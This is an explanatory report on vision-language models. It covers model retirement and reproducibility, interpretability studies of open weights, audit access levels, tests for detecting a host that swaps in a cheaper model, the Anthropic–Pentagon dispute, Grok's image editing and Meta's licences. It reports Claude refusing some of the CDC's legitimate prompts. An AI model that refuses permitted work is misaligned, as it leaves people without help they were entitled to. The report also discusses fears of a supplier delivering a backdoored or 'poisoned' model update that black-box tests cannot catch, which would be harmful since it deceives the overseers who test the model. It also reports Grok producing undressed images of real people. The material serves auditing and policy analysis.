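Google disclosed its October 2026 switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash in the release notes, but it would have surprised any customer who didn't read them that day. A company can catch both announced and unannounced changes by running the same labelled pictures every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. With a model as cheap as Muse Ember, 750 pictures would cost about 68 cents.

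### Upkeep of a self-hosted model

A supplier cannot retire a model that a company runs from its own copy of the weights, but the company has to maintain the system itself. Software for running models, such as vLLM, changes often, and an update may change some answers by altering how the software prepares images or rounds numbers, even though the weights are the same.

*Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026) names the exact model files and vLLM version (0.21.0) used in the experiments. That is good practice for research, but a business can't stay on one version forever, because old versions don't get security fixes. After installing the fixes, it has to run its test documents again, much as it would after a supplier's change. But it can choose when to update, and it can go back to the previous version if accuracy drops.

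The hardware ages as well. A card may fail after a few years, and newer software may not support an old one. Moving to a different GPU is another reason to retest. The knowledge in the weights also goes out of date, so a model from 2024 won't recognise a product launched in 2026 unless the prompt describes it or the company fine-tunes the model. A closed snapshot has the same problem. If the model starts making strange errors, the company usually has no supplier to call.

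Customers who use an open-weight model through a host avoid most of this work, but the host can still retire the model. In mid-2026, Microsoft listed 13 June as the end date for two open-weight models that accept images, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. Unlike GPT-4o's customers, those using the smaller Llama model could keep it fairly easily, because its weights need only about 22 GB at 16 bits.

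### Repeating old research

Retirement also makes many published tests impossible to repeat. Suppliers are already retiring the closed models in the John Hancock study. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December and GPT-4.1 on 14 January. Other clouds may keep some of these models a little longer. After that, nobody outside the suppliers will be able to investigate why Claude got so many dates wrong, though anyone with a copy of the Qwen2.5-VL weights from the same study can still run them.

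Glenn argues that research on using language models with databases should rely on open-weight models for this reason and because experiments cost much less to repeat. The full set of tests cost $0.58 with a small Gemma model on a rented 16 GB card, compared with $226.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a different model, so repeating those tests through the Gemini API under the same model name would give different results.

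Open weights are only a partial answer. Glenn's small models kept up with closed ones on text but did worse on images, so researchers who need the best accuracy on images may still have to use a closed model. Glenn also used quantised files that other people made from Google's models. Anyone who wants to repeat the work in ten years would be safer keeping a copy of those files, since the uploaders can delete them.

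After a supplier retires a closed model, often only its old scores remain. Roboflow's *Vision Evals (legacy)* keeps results for 77 models on 67 image questions, including models that nobody can run again. These scores can't be compared with those on Roboflow's current test, which uses different questions. Nobody can therefore measure exactly how much better a new model is than one that was retired before the test changed.

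Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. It still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in line with their number. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no promise to preserve weights. Some customers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which might suit a large bank but is unlikely to help a university group that wants to rerun a test on 750 cheques.

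## LLaVA and its successors: what outsiders can examine

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its internal calculations, change them and see how the answer changes, whereas API customers can only send questions and read answers. Researchers have used open weights to study how vision-language models process pictures. Early studies often used LLaVA, a model from 2023, and later ones used Qwen, Gemma and Molmo models. Researchers have located where LLaVA represents a pictured object and found that several models often answer wrongly even when their internal calculations contain the right information, but they still can't explain most individual errors.

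Open weights also let outsiders run some checks without the developer's help. A government can test a downloaded model on its own servers, and a customer can check whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises.

### Removing an object from LLaVA's tokens

LLaVA 1.5 converts each picture into 576 visual tokens, one for each patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, wanted to know whether the information about an object is in the tokens for that part of the picture or spread over all of them. They proceeded as follows:

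1. They chose pictures with one small object of a given kind, covering about 2% to 4% of the image. They kept a picture only if LLaVA named the object correctly and failed to do so once noise covered it, which ruled out guessing from the surroundings. This left 4,318 pictures.
2. They replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token calculated from 50,000 other pictures, which contains nothing specific to the picture.
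3. They asked LLaVA to describe the picture or to say whether the object was in it. In a third test, they used 100 pictures with hand-written questions such as "What is on the bed?"

The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Hand-written question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
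| Tokens with the most influence on the answer | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing about 33 tokens in and around the object, 6% of the total, harmed the model's performance far more than replacing 40 random ones. Replacing only the object's own tokens had a much smaller effect, so the neighbouring tokens apparently contain some of the information too. An API customer could cover the object with a black box, but that would only show that the model's answer depends on the object being visible.

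The percentages for the first two tests differ by multiples of about 2.5 points, which suggests that they come from only about 40 pictures. The results for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, differ by much smaller steps and show the same pattern. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens in LLaVA-Phi made 83% of descriptions and 86% of yes/no answers wrong.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used a different method in *Where To Look?* and got a different result. They degraded a picture, restored the internal vector for one patch at a time, and measured how much of the model's original output came back. The most influential patches were often outside the object. In six vision-language models, a patch's influence had almost no correlation with its overlap with the object (between −0.02 and 0.09).

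Both results can be right. Restoring one patch of a car may help little while the rest is still blurred, whereas Neo and colleagues removed the whole object at once. They also selected pictures in which the answer depended on a small object. The newer results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a model always relies on the part of the picture a person would look at.

Neo and colleagues also tried to trace how the information reaches the answer. Models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the object and adjacent tokens to the last token, where the answer forms. Even with this path blocked in every layer, LLaVA kept 67% of its performance on the hand-written questions. Some of the information must therefore take another route, which the researchers did not identify.

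### Reading visual tokens as words

A language model normally turns its internal vectors into words only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after earlier layers, which gives a rough reading of what a vector represents there. For a patch showing a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues got word fragments such as "swe" and "diam", probably from "sweater" and "diamond". But even in the best layer for each picture, only 23.7% of a large object's tokens gave the object's name. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

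These low figures were partly due to the method. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared each visual token with the model's own vectors for words in nearly three million image captions and listed the closest matches. A patch from a clock tower, for example, matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. Across 15 models, this gave a meaningful description for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The figure was 86% for Molmo-7B-D but only about a third for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the researchers do not settle why the models differ.

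The researchers trained nine of the 15 models themselves, using captions that Ai2 had published with the first Molmo. Access to both weights and data let them change one part at a time, such as the image encoder, and repeat the measurement.

The 68% figure is generous because a token counted if any of its five closest words matched something in the picture, even outside the token's own patch. GPT-5 judged the matches, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human ones across 1,020 cases. OpenAI is about to retire GPT-5, so other researchers will soon need a different judge. More importantly, Krojer and colleagues did not study whether a token's readable content affects the model's answers.

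### Why counting words is easier than counting objects

Vision-language models are usually better at counting the word "banana" in a list than bananas in a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote matching picture and text versions of five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and naming the country where a landmark stands.

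For each version they identified a circuit, the smallest set of the model's components that reproduces at least 80% of its performance. To find it, they estimated how much the answer would change if each component's output were replaced with its output on a question with a different answer. The picture and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average.

The researchers then swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer made little difference to performance, so these parts do much the same job in both circuits. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the text to be analysed reduced performance to the level of random components.

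The vectors for pictures gradually became more like those for the equivalent text, but mostly in late layers, after the model had passed the information on. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the late vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again. This required no training and raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average, closing 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on recognising people and landmarks to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene.

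The reported gains come from the best of many pairs of layers tried, so they may be slightly too high. The cause of the remaining two-thirds of the gap is unknown.

### Right information, wrong answer

If a model calls a red traffic light green, the encoder may have missed the colour, or the language model may have failed to use it. The two faults look the same from outside, but a better encoder would help only with the first.

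*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 493 pictures with altered colours, such as a blue banana. In most of the models, the internal vectors for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one about as much when the model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue". The models had registered the colour in both cases, but the association of bananas with yellow sometimes outweighed it. Larger models made this mistake less often. Qwen2-VL favoured the colour in the picture 75% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion.

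*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each fault occurs with ordinary photos. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal data whether the right colour, material or shape is represented there. The probe found the right information in 84.4% of the cases LLaVA-1.6-7B got wrong and 70.0% of those Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong.

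A probe can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a minimum. Let *u* be the true share of errors in which the model had the right information. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. After the researchers added noise to the object, it found nothing in about 69%, judging by the published results. If the probe finds nothing at least that often when the information is completely missing, then

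(1 − *u*) × 0.69 ≤ 0.156

and *u* is at least about 77%. The researchers give the minimum as 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These figures would be too high if the probe often guesses from context, for example by associating grass with green even when the model has not registered the colour.

An experiment supports the diagnosis. Veikherman and colleagues corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the right information, compared with 12% of other errors, by increasing the models' attention to the object. However, the method works only if someone has already marked the object. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gained at most 3.8 points by adjusting internal vectors, and some settings made the answers worse.

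*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar fault on questions about art styles. For 33.3% of those questions, the model contained the relevant information but did not express it in the answer.

Together, these studies make it likely that small open models often make errors because they fail to use visual information. They don't show that the same is true of Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which outsiders can't examine in this way. They also provide little evidence about misread cheques, because reading small print depends more on how much detail the encoder captures.

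### Levels of access for an audit

An audit is a structured examination of a system, often by someone other than its developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it makes possible | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen questions | Test sets, hand-written trick questions | Any API |
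| Grey-box | Also some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token | Seeing how close the model came to another answer | Some APIs |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The experiments described above, unrestricted fine-tuning | Open-weight models |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its origin, looking for leaked test questions | Partly, for fully open models |

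Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if one of the model's numbers changed slightly.

White-box access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee outside-the-box access to information such as its training data. Qwen3.8-27B's weights are open, for example, but its training data are undisclosed. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked, which they could not have found by studying the weights alone.

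### Are questions and answers enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. An API also hides whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it. The model's own explanations don't solve this, since they often don't match how it reached the answer.

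One example is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with API access can only compare answers to sample conversations, but one with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a few hundred similar answers, but, like the colour probe, the classifier may miss information that is there.

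In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and notes that test results show how the system behaves in practice. The method also works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access.

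Suppliers can also grant deeper access without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's experiments on the supplier's servers, so the weights stay there. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors work on site, under contracts with penalties for leaks. These arrangements could give auditors training data and internal test results, which most open-weight releases leave out. But the supplier decides who gets in, unless a law requires disclosure, and other researchers can't repeat the audit.

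Suppliers can also study their own models and publish the results. Anthropic has done this with Claude, and Nikankin and colleagues cite its circuit research as a precedent for their own. Outsiders can learn from the method but can't check the findings on Claude itself.

Open weights don't guarantee that researchers can understand a model. Krojer and colleagues could describe most of Molmo's visual tokens but didn't know whether those tokens affect its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly.

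Deeper access is most justified when an auditor needs to know why a model fails or whether a repair addressed the cause. A bank that only wants to know how often a model misreads cheques will learn more from testing it on 750 labelled cheques than from any probe of its internals.

### A government test of a downloaded model

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API or needing the company's permission or help.

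CAISI ran the model with 8-bit weights, apparently the version that Z.ai itself serves. It first checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. Mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

CAISI's evaluation contradicted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on this test. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by only 12 points. Because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, it could also keep its unpublished questions from Z.ai.

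Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In an April evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. Both lags are longer than the two to four months Raschka found for most leading open-weight models, perhaps because CAISI includes tests that developers have not seen.

GLM-5.2 doesn't accept images, so these results don't cover vision, but a government could test an open vision-language model in the same way. Kimi K3, which does accept images, shows why the timing of a release matters. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, came out on 23 July, four days before the weights did. It covers only computer security, and the institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

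Although GLM-5.2's weights were available, CAISI mostly asked the model questions and scored the answers. The main benefit of the available weights was independence from Z.ai, which could not refuse access or change the model during the test. For the closed American models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get and which presumably required the suppliers' cooperation.

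CAISI warns that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API or another host might give different results from testing the downloaded weights, especially on safeguards. A customer who uses a hosted version therefore needs some way to tell whether the host is running the model that was tested.

### Is the host running the right model?

A host can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, such as an 8-billion-parameter version instead of a 70-billion one. A host can also swap models by accident. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a good test has to detect swaps, even those the host tries to hide, without accusing honest hosts. Identifying a model by its writing style is often unreliable, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

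Honest hosts also differ from one another. They may use different temperature settings, penalties for repetition or hidden instructions, and all of these change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for text models that allows for such differences:

1. The customer collects a batch of answers from the host.
2. The customer, or an auditor, runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how probable each answer would be under it. A less probable answer has a higher "surprisal", the negative logarithm of its probability.
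3. Software compares each answer's surprisal with what is typical for the real model at a given temperature *T*:

excess = (surprisal of the answer − typical surprisal at *T*) / standard deviation at *T*

4. The test looks for individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature.

A different setting shifts the whole batch together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. Suppose a host answers 20 of 200 requests with another model, and the excess is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for genuine answers and 3 for substituted ones. The batch average rises by only 0.3, which a change of temperature could also cause. But about 21 answers would have an excess above 2, compared with about 5 from an honest host.

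The customer's copy of the model would have to receive each image at the same resolution as the host's copy. Otherwise, a host that only shrinks large images might appear to have swapped the model.

The test is fairly cheap for Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one large GPU. To run it on Kimi K3, the customer would have to rent several servers, though one or two hours might be enough.

Customers can't run this test on GPT-6.2 Astra or any other closed model, because they have no copy to compare with. They can regularly rerun a set of labelled pictures to see whether the answers change, but they can't tell whether the supplier has replaced the model, changed a setting or added a filter.

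## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who controls a closed model in use

Under an unusual arrangement, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ran its version of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, inside government systems, where Anthropic could not see, alter or stop it. In March 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless declared Anthropic a security risk, partly because it feared the company might disable Claude during a military operation.

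The government later dropped that claim. The dispute then shifted to future versions of Claude and the behaviour Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a different law.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these models allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lethal autonomous warfare would include, for example, a system in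 which Claude identifies a military target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the weapon.

The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

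On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to impose this ban on companies. Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

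The formal designations followed on 3 March. The Pentagon used two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage an information-technology product, take data from it or manipulate it |
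| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

### Could Anthropic switch off an installed model?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo behind the designation that Judge Lin reviewed. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors.

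Anthropic answered with statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business. They described the arrangement as follows:

- An installed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- Anthropic cannot patch a model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks.
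- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

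According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not switch off an installed model. The remaining fear was that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version with a hidden flaw. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could also hide a flaw in an update.

The point about other suppliers is more convincing. Tests with sample prompts can't rule out a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, which is one reason Casper and colleagues consider black-box audits inadequate. That limit also applies to any closed model the Pentagon might buy instead, and the government identified no sign that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or planned to.

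The government had also undercut its own case. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government told the California court the designation under § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic had poisoned the model, using it to write that software could introduce flaws there too.

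Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. By his account, its executives said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Such a call would be a serious burden during an operation, but the limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means to block an operation until the Pentagon called.

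### What a supplier still controls

The table compares a supplier's usual means of control over a model on its own servers with Anthropic's control over Claude Gov.

| Means of control | Model on the supplier's servers | Claude Gov in government systems |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The supplier can look for violations and act on them | The contract applies, but Anthropic can't see or block violations |
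| Filters | Can block requests or answers | Software gives prompts a risk score but can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Logs | The supplier can keep and read them | Anthropic can't see the prompts |
| Updates | The supplier can replace the model | Anthropic can offer a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
| Account suspension | Stops use at once | Can't stop an installed model, though Anthropic could withhold new ones |
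| Training | Shapes what the model will do | Shapes what the model will do |

Training is the only one of these controls that works just as well after a model is installed. A filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the system can leave it out. A model's learned tendency to refuse certain requests is part of its weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. Someone with open weights can weaken that tendency by fine-tuning the model, but the user of an installed closed model normally has to ask the supplier for a different version.

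The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into such refusals in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts for legitimate work, possibly because questions about dangerous germs resemble questions about biological weapons, which Anthropic trains Claude not to help with. The agency needed Anthropic's help to change the restrictions, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

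Few customers can expect an arrangement like the Pentagon's. A company that buys a closed model through a commercial cloud usually gets access to a service rather than an isolated copy. The supplier's filters may still apply, and the supplier can retire the model, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Lin found that § 3252 covers secret sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

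Lin's strongest evidence was how officials behaved. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin concluded that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. She cancelled the designation and entered final judgment for the company (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

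The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. The appeals court declined to suspend it in April, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked instead about the model's unpredictability (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might introduce new red lines.

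Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They gave three reasons why Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".
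- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

None of these reasons requires remote access, so Anthropic's evidence about installed models does not refute them.

The point about training is well supported, since Anthropic openly says it shapes Claude's behaviour this way. The other two have less support in the facts Judge Lin recorded. The refusals she described involved the CDC's commercial model, not Claude Gov. The dispute over the military operation seems to have begun when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. The government identified nothing Anthropic then did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

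The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement, because the 2018 law covers "any person", not only adversaries. It is harder to determine whether a supplier can be said to manipulate its own product by imposing a restriction it announces openly. If so, the law might apply to almost any supplier that trains a model to refuse requests, including most large AI companies. The Pentagon could answer that it is concerned only with refusals that interfere with lawful military work.

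The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That is the majority's position, so the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

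Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the hearing that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This would work for direct purchases, but the Pentagon also wanted to keep Claude out of its contractors' products. Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors too, and found no explanation of why the Pentagon considered those rules inadequate.

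On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

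### How xAI restricted Grok

The Pentagon feared that a supplier would restrict a model too much, but in January 2026 regulators complained that Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok too little. Users of the social network X were asking Grok to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The feature produces pictures rather than text, but xAI controls it in the same way as a closed vision-language model.

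On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but the practice continued. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the following days, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

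A supplier can make a change like this for all users at once, without asking them to install anything. It would not have worked on copies of an open-weight image editor running on people's own computers. The change stopped much of the harm, but xAI made it only after about two weeks of public complaints, and reporters could still produce such pictures with the separate Grok app afterwards. Regulators could threaten fines or block the service, but they depended on xAI to change the model.

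### A safeguard and a dependence

A supplier's limits on how its model is used can protect people from mass surveillance where the law has gaps. They can also keep the model out of jobs it does badly, and the supplier may know the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Anthropic made both arguments to the Pentagon.

But Anthropic's contractual limits were a weak safeguard on installed models, because the company would not have known if the Pentagon had violated them. It would have had to learn of a violation from a whistleblower or a news report and then go to court. Training Claude to refuse forbidden tasks would work without monitoring, but Claude would have to recognise such a task from the prompt. An analyst could split the surveillance of a city into thousands of ordinary-looking questions about single photos. Stricter training might catch more of these but would also block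 more legitimate work, as at the CDC.

The opposing view is that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations a government can carry out. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

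The concern is reasonable for any customer that can't do its work without a particular model. But that doesn't mean the customer must be able to punish the supplier, and the ruling may increase the government's dependence if it discourages companies from selling to it. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates more uncertainty for contractors.

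A government could instead reduce its dependence by testing several models on the same tasks and keeping a second one ready. It could also use an open-weight model, which it can inspect and retrain, although by Raschka's measure the best American one was about six months behind the leading closed models in December. The developer could not switch off the government's copy or change it without the government's consent. The developer also could not do what xAI did with Grok, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

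## Meta's licences: who controls an open-weight model after release

A developer can't recall weights it has released, but it can attach legal conditions to them and keep its later models closed. Meta has done both. It barred companies based in the European Union from using the Llama models that process images, and then launched its next family, Muse, as a closed service. In 2026 it released the weights of two Muse models. It attached almost no conditions to Muse Glimmer but several to the much larger Muse Spark Open, which probably disqualify that model from the lighter rules that European law applies to open models.

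### The European exclusion

In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two models that accept images, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and two smaller text-only models. Its use policy withheld the image models from users based in the EU. Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, the licence's rights "are not being granted to you" if you are a person domiciled in the EU or a company with its principal place of business there.

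Whether the clause applies depends on where the company is based, not on where its servers are. A French retailer could not lawfully run the 11-billion-parameter model on its own computers or on a rented American server. An American retailer could build the model into an app and offer it in France, because the clause exempts end users of such products. French companies could still use the two text models in Llama 3.2, but Llama 4 had no text-only alternative because both of the models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, take images.

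In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would hold back its multimodal models because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was how it could train on Europeans' data under data protection law, rather than the EU's new AI Act. The restriction mainly hurt European developers, and its exemption for end users fits that concern poorly, because the same models could still reach Europeans inside other companies' products.

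### From Llama to Muse

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. At first it offered API access only to selected partners, and Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Muse Glimmer followed on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, for uses such as analysing private documents on the owner's computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists quantised versions with a separate encoder for images. Fortune (2026) reports that on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models, and the company said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

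Meta kept that promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta built it by giving Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, further safety training. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to open the newer Muse Spark 1.3, and that it launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model three days before the October release.

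Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then said openly that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them, which Constantin considers close to the opposite of Wang's position. The two statements are compatible if selling access to a model counts as releasing it, but then Zuckerberg's remark is not an argument for open weights.

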